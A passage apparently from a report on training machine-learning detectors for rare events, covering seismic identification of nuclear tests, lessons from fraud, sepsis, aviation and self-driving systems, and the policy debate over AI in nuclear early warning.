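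An analyst who checks each result can use a model that is 90 percent accurate, but an automatic alarm needs higher accuracy. *Nuclear explosion monitoring with machine learning*, a poster from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes an earlier global model as not accurate enough to process millions of recordings a day, because missing an explosion is unacceptable.

### Chemical explosions and simulated seismograms

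Mining blasts are the most plentiful substitute for nuclear tests, but miners usually fire many charges in quick succession, whereas a nuclear device releases its energy all at once. A single buried charge of chemical explosive is a closer match. The Source Physics Experiments in Nevada are a series of such explosions, surrounded by many instruments. The five in Kong and colleagues' data set took place in granite between 2011 and 2016.

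They were mainly meant to find out why explosions produce any S waves at all, since a perfectly even outward push would not. According to Walter and colleagues, early results suggest that the blast makes rock slip along existing cracks, which produces high-frequency S waves, and that uneven rock near the explosion turns other waves into S waves at lower frequencies.

Barama and colleagues also ran their network on these experiments to see whether chemical explosions can stand in for nuclear ones. Chemical explosions probably can for some purposes. *Was That Explosion Chemical or Nuclear?* (2023), an article from PNNL, a US government laboratory, explains that seismologists cannot necessarily tell the two apart. This similarity helps with training, just as test missiles are good stand-ins for armed ones because their plumes are similar. It also means that seismic waves alone may not prove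 that a test was nuclear.

Simulated seismograms work well for some features and poorly for others. Walter and colleagues matched the slow waves from the 1982 Nevada test with a simulation of a simple outward push. But no model yet predicts an explosion's S waves from its depth, size and surrounding rock, so anyone simulating the P/S ratio, the feature that worked best in new regions, would have to guess the S-wave half. Another option is to simulate sound waves in the air. In the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New method can aid nuclear explosion detection*, a researcher describes building a library of artificial explosion signals so that computers can learn to recognise large explosions with a single microphone.

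Researchers also use chemical explosions where there are almost no nuclear examples. A state can hide a test by firing the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the vibrations that reach the surrounding rock, a method seismologists call decoupling. The best-known nuclear example is Sterling, a 380-ton American test in a salt cavity in 1966. Its seismic signals were about 70 times weaker than they would have been if the explosive had been packed tightly in rock. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the explosion imitated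 a decoupled test of the kind American officials accuse China of conducting.

### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 let seismologists check methods developed on older tests elsewhere. Comparing body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms) had worked for decades at other sites but was unreliable at this one. The first three tests had a higher Ms than other explosions with a similar mb, which made them look more like earthquakes. Nobody had fully understood why the method worked at the other sites.

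The P/S ratio did better. Using recordings from Mudanjiang in north-east China, Walter and colleagues found that it clearly separated all six tests from earthquakes in the region. But about eight and a half minutes after the sixth test, there was another event, apparently the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. Its P/S ratio was like an earthquake's, though the team could tell it apart by comparing slow and fast vibrations within its S waves. A model with only the labels "explosion" and "earthquake" would have had no correct label for the collapse.

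Barama and colleagues kept the six North Korean tests out of their network's training data and describe the results on them as promising. A newer statistical method, which combines several measurements, also identified all six. According to Newswise's *Nuclear tests detectable with 99 accuracy*, it raised the success rate on 140 known American explosions from 82 to 99 percent. These researchers already knew about the North Korean tests when they designed their methods, so the results are weaker evidence than identifying later tests would have been. Even if the six tests were independent, identifying all of them would show with 95 percent confidence only that a method misses fewer than about 39 percent of such explosions, and all six took place at one site.

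The labels are also open to doubt. North Korea declared its second test nuclear, but the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* notes that it may have been a non-nuclear explosion designed to look like a nuclear one. By one estimate, a nuclear test would have had to keep more than 99.9 percent of its radioactive material from escaping.

### The event of 22 June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion about 720 kilometres away at China's Lop Nur test site, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He said the data did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast and that China had used decoupling to hide the test. China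 called the claim unfounded and an excuse for the United States to resume its own testing.

The CTBTO (2026) confirmed only that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". They were about 60 kilometres apart by its published coordinates, although location estimates can be far off for weak signals. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network can identify events consistent with nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these were far below that level. He said it was not possible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. Yeaw had spoken of "a singular explosion", so the accounts differ even on the number of events.

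A rough calculation shows why decoupling matters to the dispute. A common formula for explosions packed tightly in hard rock is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. If 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude, Y is about 0.005, or five tonnes of TNT. A cavity that weakened the signal as much as Sterling's did would allow a yield of nearly 400 tonnes. The same faint signal is therefore compatible with a small conventional explosion and with a nuclear test of military interest. The P/S ratio may not settle the matter, because at that distance the S wave of such a small earthquake could be too weak to see.

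Outside experts have not settled whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images and no event at the site in several public earthquake databases, though those databases may omit events this small. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from a Polish research institute, reports that non-governmental experts doubted the claim. The earthquake scientist Lori Dengler titled her 2026 *Not My Fault* newspaper column on the subject "A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe."

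In a similar, earlier dispute, the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer proposed that North Korea had secretly tested in 2010. American seismologists checked recordings from the open station at Mudanjiang. According to Richards (2015), one of the team, they concluded that there had been no tightly packed explosion above about a ton near the test site on the five days De Geer had suggested. Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen then published seismic evidence for a small test on 12 May 2010, one day after the last of those dates. In State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University publication, Richards warned that a false alarm could "start a war."

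### What missile warning has less of

Seismologists can use the same physics everywhere if they correct for the local rock. The closest equivalent in missile warning is the minimum speed a missile needs for a long-range flight. Kong and colleagues' results suggest giving a launch detector such measurements directly instead of relying on it to find them in the images. Physics helps much less with telling an attack from a test.

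Missile warning also has less open data. Researchers who distrust a seismic model can test it on public recordings, including those of real nuclear explosions. Linville and colleagues found wrong labels this way, and Richards's team could challenge a claimed test. Almost nobody outside government can test a model on warning-satellite archives. Even with open data, explosions are harder to detect when their signals overlap with those of earthquakes. One detection method's success rate fell to 37 percent when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of an explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?*. Researchers could measure that drop because they had real examples of both signals, which the developers of a raid detector do not have.

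The largest difference from missile warning is time. When Linville and colleagues gave a network only about the first nine seconds of each signal, instead of 90, its accuracy on whole events fell to about 94 percent. Seismologists can wait for the rest of the signal, request data from other stations and look for radioactive gas. They still disagree about the event at Lop Nur more than six years later. A crew has only minutes to assess an equally ambiguous report of a missile launch.

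## What do fraud detection, medicine, aviation and self-driving cars show about learning from rare events?

Banks, hospitals, airlines and car companies also have to recognise events that make up a tiny share of their data. Their methods for training on few examples and testing the result would help developers of an attack detector. But each method eventually depends on real events to show whether the model was right.

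### Credit card fraud

The usual public data set for fraud research contains 284,807 purchases that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Only 492 of them, or 0.17 percent, were fraudulent (Hayat and Magnier, 2025, *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*). Researchers call this class imbalance, and it means that a program that approved every purchase would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

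One remedy is reweighting, which makes each mistake on a fraud count w times as much in training as a mistake on a legitimate purchase. Suppose that among purchases that look alike, a share π is fraudulent. Training then looks for the score p that minimises

−w π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p)

and the minimum is where

p / (1 − p) = w × π / (1 − π)

So reweighting multiplies the odds of fraud by w. To give the two classes equal total weight in this data set, w has to be 284,315 / 492, or about 578. A purchase with a 1 percent chance of being fraudulent then gets a score of 0.85. If the model is flexible enough to fit the data, a bank that flags purchases scoring above 0.5 after reweighting could flag the same purchases without reweighting by lowering its threshold to about 0.0017.

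SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates extra frauds instead. It picks a real fraud xᵢ and one of the five other frauds most similar to it, xⱼ, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ (xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ between 0 and 1

If the two frauds were purchases of 100 euros at 2 a.m. and 300 euros at 4 a.m., and λ is 0.5, the new fraud is a purchase of 200 euros at 3 a.m. Such midpoints are plausible for purchases but less so for missiles. If one missile's plume dims after 60 seconds, when a stage separates, and another's dims after 80, the brightness curve halfway between theirs has two shallow dips, a pattern neither missile would produce. SMOTE also needs at least two real examples, so it can't generate synthetic data for a nuclear raid.

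More than 34,000 works cite SMOTE, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found that new variants beat the original in 79 percent of the decided comparisons in their inventors' own papers. In independent studies, the benefit of oversampling shrinks once researchers use a strong model and tune its threshold. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022) reports that balancing the classes could improve weak models, but strong models without balancing still predicted better. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) partly disagrees, citing a comparison in which oversampling improved two strong models and criticising earlier work for leaving out undersampling and newer generators.

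Researchers agree more widely that balancing the classes distorts a model's probabilities. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* simulated data in which 1 percent of cases were events. After the classes were balanced, the models typically overstated the odds of an event by a factor of at least 90, close to the 99 that the formula predicts. Recalibrating the scores corrected this, and Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, recommends recalibration whenever people base decisions on the probabilities.

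A bank can recalibrate because it knows roughly how common fraud is. Developers of an attack detector could use the same formula, but they would have to guess how common attacks are. In the earlier example of a million events a day and one attack a century, an event that scores 0.99 on a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events has about a three in a billion chance of being an attack.

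Oversampling can also make test results misleading if researchers run SMOTE on all their data before splitting off a test set. The test set then contains synthetic frauds that closely resemble the training frauds they were made from. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37 percent of studies applying SMOTE make this mistake. Hayat and Magnier deliberately made it with a very simple network, which then caught 99.9 percent of frauds. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* found that the mistake made models look much better than chance in a simulation with purely random data, where no model can beat guessing.

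The test set also needs a realistic share of frauds. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025), models looked almost ideal on a test set balanced with SMOTE. With the original share of frauds, they still caught most frauds and had accuracies above 97 percent, but the paper calls those accuracies misleading. At 97 percent accuracy, a model would misclassify about 8,500 purchases in the full data set, 17 times the number of frauds.

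These precautions apply directly to missile warning. If developers make 100 variants of one recorded launch, with different clouds and brightness, they should keep all 100 in either the training set or the test set. Barama and Kong likewise kept each nuclear test site in only one of the two sets.

### Late labels and criminals who adapt

A bank often finds out about a fraud only when the cardholder reports it. Suppose cardholders take more than a month to report half of all frauds. If the bank trains a model on last month's purchases, at least half of the frauds among them will be labeled "legitimate". The bank can wait three months for better labels, but criminals may have changed their methods by then. And if the bank blocks a suspicious purchase, it may never learn whether the purchase was fraudulent.

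Criminals adapt quickly because they get feedback too. They can try a small purchase with a stolen card, see whether the bank declines it, and change the amount or the shop. In a fair test, the model is therefore trained on older purchases and tested on newer ones. Hayat and Magnier list the lack of such tests among the field's main faults. The public data set covers only two days, which is too short to show how a model's performance declines over time.

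Banks can cope with fraudsters who change their methods because each new method produces victims, whose complaints become labels for the next round of training. But a state can keep a new decoy hidden until it attacks.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early, but its first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

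In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, comparing its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Of those stays, 2,552, or about 7 percent, involved sepsis. According to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without only 63 percent of the time, an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

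At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics, so it added little to what the staff were doing anyway.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. A model can score well under one definition of sepsis and badly under another. Launch archives have the same problem, as the differing counts of Iraq's missiles in 1991 show.

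Researchers who later tested the model suspect that it relied partly on records of tests and treatments ordered by doctors who already thought a patient might have sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes their analysis of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 percent when they used only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent, barely better than chance, when they used only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

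The sepsis model relied on a clue that was predictive but useless for its purpose, as did the chest X-ray networks that learned which hospital an image came from. A warning model could do the same if its inputs included signs that crews were already worried, such as a raised alert level. Its score would then look like independent confirmation of the crews' judgement, even though it was partly based on that judgement.

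Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, using the scores it had given in daily use. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The old model reached 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement followed a series of outside tests that had exposed the first version's faults.

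Hospitals still cannot rely on one general result. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. Staff would have to check between 21 and 35 alerts, many of them false, for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The result also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC for the second version of 0.86 when each stay is counted once, but 0.62 when every score is counted. A missile detector's miss rate will similarly depend on whether it is calculated per missile or per image.

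The University of Michigan switched off the first model's alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift from the pandemic as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital. Doctors could still examine patients without the alerts, but missile-warning crews can't observe a launch without their sensors.

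Warning agencies could test a new detector the way hospitals tested sepsis models, by running it for years beside the existing system without showing its output to crews. They could measure its false alarms at each site, but without real attacks they could not measure how many it would miss. The Michigan team could measure misses because it had 2,552 cases of sepsis from ten months at one hospital, and it found that the model missed two-thirds of them.

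### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a likely collision and tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how American researchers replaced the rules in the older system, TCAS, with a table optimised by computer. The new system, ACAS X, is the strongest precedent for using simulation to prepare for rare disasters, although it doesn't learn from labelled examples as a missile classifier would.

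Each entry in the table describes a situation s, such as the height difference between two aircraft, how fast each is climbing and how many seconds remain before their paths meet. For each possible instruction a, including no instruction, the table gives an expected cost:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the next situation will be s′, and the last term is the cost of the best instruction in that situation. The computer starts with aircraft that are about to collide and works backwards in time, so at each step it has already calculated the costs of the later situations. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the instruction with the lowest cost.

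A collision is far worse than an instruction, but too many instructions make pilots stop trusting the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an instruction. If an instruction reduces the risk of collision from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, it lowers the expected penalty from 0.03 to 0.015, so the system gives it. If the risk without an instruction is only 1 percent, the expected penalty is 0.01. An instruction would carry the same penalty plus any remaining risk of collision, so the system gives none.

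The calculation assumes that the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random, which is a crude approximation. Engineers therefore tested the table on a more realistic encounter model, which they built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They found the times when aircraft came close to each other and fitted two statistical networks to them. One gives the probability of each starting situation, and the other describes how the aircraft's movements change from moment to moment. A computer can sample from both to generate millions of new encounters in about the same proportions as in real traffic. The engineers spent 15 months alternately running such tests and adjusting the system.

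Knowing these proportions also lets engineers study dangerous encounters without distorting the result. If a near miss happens once in a billion encounters, ordinary sampling needs billions of runs. Engineers can instead draw mostly dangerous encounters and correct for it:

probability of a near miss ≈ (1/N) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over the simulated near misses

N is the number of simulated encounters, p(x) is how common encounter x is in real traffic, and q(x) is how common it is in the simulation. If an encounter is 1,000 times more common in the simulation than in real traffic, each near miss in it counts as a thousandth of a near miss.

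Simulation works better here than for nuclear attacks mainly because the radar tracks supply p(x), and planners who write attack scenarios have no such record.

In simulated encounters, near misses were 17 to 54 percent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Engineers also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the results to correct the simulator. They then changed the traffic alerts and the tracking software based on a nine-month trial on flights across the United States. Both systems broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to climb or descend, so analysts can look for faults in everyday use.

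The method is weaker where recordings are missing. Katz and colleagues note that some new types of aircraft may have too little data for an encounter model, so developers have to rely on expert judgement, as attack planners do. People can also behave in ways the designers did not assume. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

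Missile-warning developers could apply the method to peacetime. They could use their recordings of fires, meteors, satellite launches and clouds to model how often each occurs and in what combinations. Sampling from that model would give a good estimate of a detector's false-alarm rate. They could also test the detector with scripted flights, much as the aviation engineers did, but only with their own missiles or those of friendly states.

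### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Self-driving cars raise the question of how much failure-free experience is enough. If the probability of a failure in each trial is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

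p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, showing that a miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 attacks without a miss. The exact formula is better for a handful of trials.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied the calculation to road deaths. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

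A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs to drive much further. Measuring its death rate to within 20 percent requires observing (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that this treats the car as a complete unknown. Engineers take many precautions when they build one, so he would ask how much the miles add to their existing confidence. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the car practically never kills anyone, and think that otherwise it is as dangerous as a human driver. A hundred million miles without a death would raise their confidence to about 96 percent. Developers of an attack detector have no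 equivalent of these miles to add to their initial confidence.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, has now driven enough to provide strong evidence about injuries. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American cities up to the end of June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of roughly 1,025.

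The evidence on the worst crashes is weaker because there are so few of them. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer serious crashes over the first 220 million miles, which implies about three instead of 48. With a count that small, the true reduction could be as low as about 82 percent by chance alone, even if the figure of 48 for human drivers is exact. Waymo's total distance is also only about a thirtieth of the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 percent. Quartz (2026) also points out that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

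Self-driving car companies simulate dangers that their cars seldom meet on the road. Waymo (2023) listed collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes alongside its road data as evidence of safety. Since then, generative models have made it easier to invent scenes. In 2025 the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates driving video from several camera angles, including video of rare and dangerous situations. In February 2026 Waymo announced a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates both camera and laser-scanner data for scenes such as a tornado.

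Waymo's crash figures compare the whole car with human drivers, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from simulated scenes. But the company finds out quickly when something is wrong with the car. According to Alvarez, its fleet drives more than four million miles a week, and engineers can compare simulated pedestrians and cyclists with the ones the cars encounter. They can't check a simulated tornado this way until a car encounters a real one.

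### Five detection problems compared

The table shows how much real feedback developers get in each field. The fraud figure scales up two days of data from the public data set to a year, so it covers only one set of cardholders. The aviation figure combines Katz and colleagues' estimates of one collision per 650 million flight hours and of more than 75 million flight hours a year. The road figures are for 2013.

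| Field | Real positives a year | Speed of feedback | Adaptive opponent | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | About 90,000 in the public data set's population | Days to months, when cardholders complain | Yes, but new methods produce victims who report them | A stolen sum, or a declined purchase |
| Sepsis | Several hundred thousand hospital patients in the United States | Hours to days | No | Late treatment and possibly death, or a needless check |
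| Aircraft collisions | About one every nine years for passenger and cargo jets worldwide, but many more near misses | Immediate for collisions, and soon after each instruction to a pilot | No | Up to hundreds of deaths, or a needless climb or descent |
| Self-driving cars | About 33,000 deaths and 2.3 million reported injuries on American roads, almost all with human drivers | Immediate | Rarely | Deaths and injuries, or needless braking |
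| Nuclear missile attack | None so far | None before the first attack | Yes, and it can hide changes until the attack | No warning of an attack, or a nuclear war started by mistake |

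## Should models trained this way be used in nuclear warning?

Almost everyone who writes about AI and nuclear weapons wants a person to decide whether to launch, and many critics of AI accept some use of it in early warning. They disagree mostly about which tasks a model should do. The lack of real attack data matters much more for some tasks, such as judging intent, than for others, such as detecting single launches.

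### The case for using AI

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) divides the debate over nuclear automation into optimists and pessimists. It cites Cox and Williams (2021) among those who think AI could make early warning more accurate. A more accurate system would raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks, and a faster one would give leaders more time to think. Cox and Williams still want people to choose targets and decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

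Developers can fully test only the claim about false alarms, and a model could pass that test simply because they set a higher alarm threshold, which would also make it more likely to miss real attacks. Data from real launches can show whether the model misses single missiles, but not whether it would miss a nuclear raid.

The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, also supported using AI in early warning. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) quotes its recommendation that AI should help detect launches and combine data from several sensors, partly to "potentially eliminate false detections". That is more optimistic than the 2011 instruction, which says that commanders can never rule out anomalous reports. To learn to combine sensor data, a model needs satellite and radar recordings of the same event. Test launches provide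 these for one missile at a time, but developers would have to simulate both kinds of recording for a large raid.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* accepts that warning algorithms would have to train on simulated data, which makes flaws more likely. But it gives reasons to think that critics exaggerate the danger: militaries test new systems strictly, leaders want to keep control over escalation, and states that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike have little reason to take risks with AI.

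The point about testing is weaker than it looks, because a strict test of a raid detector would require a real raid. According to the article, the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. That caution is reassuring, but a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may be less willing to wait for validation.

### What critics conclude from the missing data

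In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue that because missile launches are rare, developers will need simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles, and errors in that intelligence will bias the model. For example, a model overtrained on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. They overstate the shortage of data for launch detection, since American crews tracked thousands of launches in two years, but they are right about nuclear raids and new missiles. They want to give the president more time, so that a false warning would do less harm, but do not call for a ban.

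Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a model trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. There have been few nuclear crises, and each depended on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. This is a good argument against using a model to interpret a crisis, but it has little bearing on a model that detects rocket plumes. Messmer thinks that AI in early warning could reduce the risk of war by giving leaders more time. She proposes that all nuclear-armed states commit to keeping AI out of launch decisions.

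AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also cites the lack of data on nuclear war as a reason not to trust AI with nuclear decisions. But there would be a case against automated launch even with unlimited training data. Cox and Williams argue that accountable people must make the moral judgement.

Some leaders might even want an automated system to be dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the public, and found some evidence, though not consistent, that nuclear threats are more credible or effective when an automated system would carry them out. Warnings about poor training data may not dissuade a state that wants to frighten its opponents.

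### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in November 2024 China agreed with the United States that people should control the decision. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop, and General Cotton said in 2025 that people would make the final decision.

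Russian officials have spoken in favour of Perimeter, an automated Soviet system. It would reportedly pass launch authority to a junior officer if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and headquarters did not respond (Depp and Scharre, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, War on the Rocks, 2024). Officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved".

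These promises still allow extensive use of AI in warning. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated chain that runs from the sensors to a recommendation for the leader. The leader would still be in the loop but would have no other information for judging the recommendation.

A ban on AI in warning would be hard to define. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that the US Air Force alone has over 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that many other sensors and networks feed into the nuclear enterprise. A military could keep AI out of the nuclear systems and still send them data that a model had already filtered. The question is not urgent in Washington for now. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is prioritizing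 AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### Four jobs for a model

Lin lists six conditions that make using AI in nuclear systems less risky. Three of them are especially relevant when real data is missing: people can check the output against the truth, they have time to review it, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. The table applies this reasoning to the four main jobs, starting with the one that has the most real data.

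| Job | Real data to check it | What developers cannot check | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing noise | Daily recordings and known launches | Whether it removes the faint plume of an unfamiliar missile | Yes, if crews can still see the unfiltered data |
| Cueing an analyst to a launch | Thousands of test, space and wartime launches | The miss rate for new missiles and unfamiliar launch areas | Yes, as a prompt to look |
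| Counting and classifying a raid | Conventional salvos of tens of missiles, and a few tests with decoys | Performance on hundreds of missiles with realistic decoys | Only as a second opinion |
| Estimating intent | Past crises and conventional invasions | The miss rate for any nuclear attack | Only to find material for analysts to read |

In the earlier example, a camera produced 2,500 chance flags a day. A noise filter that rejected 99 percent of them would leave 25. Engineers could run the filter on 3,000 known launches to check whether it rejects those too. If it kept them all, and the launches were independent, they could say with 95 percent confidence that it rejects fewer than one in 1,000 launches of those kinds.

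A model that cues an analyst also gets regular feedback, because radar tracks or launch announcements often show within minutes or days whether it was right. In a large raid, a model's count should appear beside a simple count of plumes so crews notice if the two differ.

Lin considers intent a poor subject for AI because judging it is subjective. Others are more hopeful. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, says that interest has grown partly because of reports that commercial AI systems predicted events leading up to the invasion of Ukraine. But a few successes are weak evidence without knowing how many models failed. If 20 independent models each had a 10 percent chance of predicting an invasion by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 88 percent. A nuclear strike may also need few visible preparations, whereas an invasion force takes months to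 assemble.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use AI and language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. Planners could use such a model in peacetime to suggest ways a conflict might escalate, when they have time to question its suggestions, but they have no data to show that its probabilities would be right in a crisis.

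### Human analysts have never seen an attack either

Supporters of AI can reply that human analysts also lack experience of nuclear attacks. Crews train on exercises, and the planners who write those exercises may also write the scenarios used to train a model. Nobody has measured how often a crew would miss a nuclear raid, so critics can't show that people would do better.

One advantage of human analysts is that they can give reasons others can check. Petrov could say that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and a colleague could verify this. Tamburrini notes that a neural network may rely on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person, and that a good explanation often requires causal reasoning that these networks lack. People don't always know why they reached a conclusion, but their reasons are still useful if someone can check them.

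People can also draw on context that is missing from the sensor data. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have reported an attack, because a realistic exercise includes everything the sensors would show in a real attack. Lin's argument depends on where the AI gets its data, since the satellites and radars themselves detected nothing. Developers could add news and intelligence reports to the model's inputs, but then they would need examples of what those reports look like before a nuclear attack.

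Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three officers has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a warning. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 cases. Three copies of one model with the same error rate will all be wrong once in 10 cases.

Officers' errors are not fully independent either, especially if they all trained on the same exercises. A crew that trained on the same scenarios as the model may also make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for relying on the crew to catch them. Planners could reduce this problem by training crews on some scenarios withheld from the model.

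### Existing rules also assume signatures

Another reply is that older warning systems also depend on assumptions about what a missile looks like. According to Hayes, US Strategic Command measures its warning system's effectiveness partly with taxonomies of missile types. The Soviet system that raised Petrov's false alarm didn't use machine learning, but it still reported sunlight as missiles.

But engineers can find and correct an assumption more easily when it is written as a rule. Suppose a program classifies a missile as intercontinental only if its motors burn for at least 180 seconds. When North Korea tests the Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds, an engineer can find that number and change it. A neural network may have learned a similar limit, but as Lin explains, what the network has learned is spread over a vast number of parameters that people can't read as rules. Engineers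 might discover the limit only when the network misclassifies the missile.

Messmer also says that rule-based systems make consistent decisions, while a neural network's decisions cannot necessarily be replicated. This overstates the difference, because engineers can keep a trained network's parameters fixed so that it gives the same recording the same score. It is much harder to predict how a small change in the recording would affect the score.

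For launch detection, developers can compare a network with readable rules by running both on the same real launches and fires. If the network misses fewer launches at the same false-alarm rate, it is probably the better choice for alerting an analyst, even though it is harder to understand. No such test exists for a nuclear raid. Readable rules have an advantage there, because experts can at least examine the assumptions they can't test.

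### Safeguards for models trained on synthetic data

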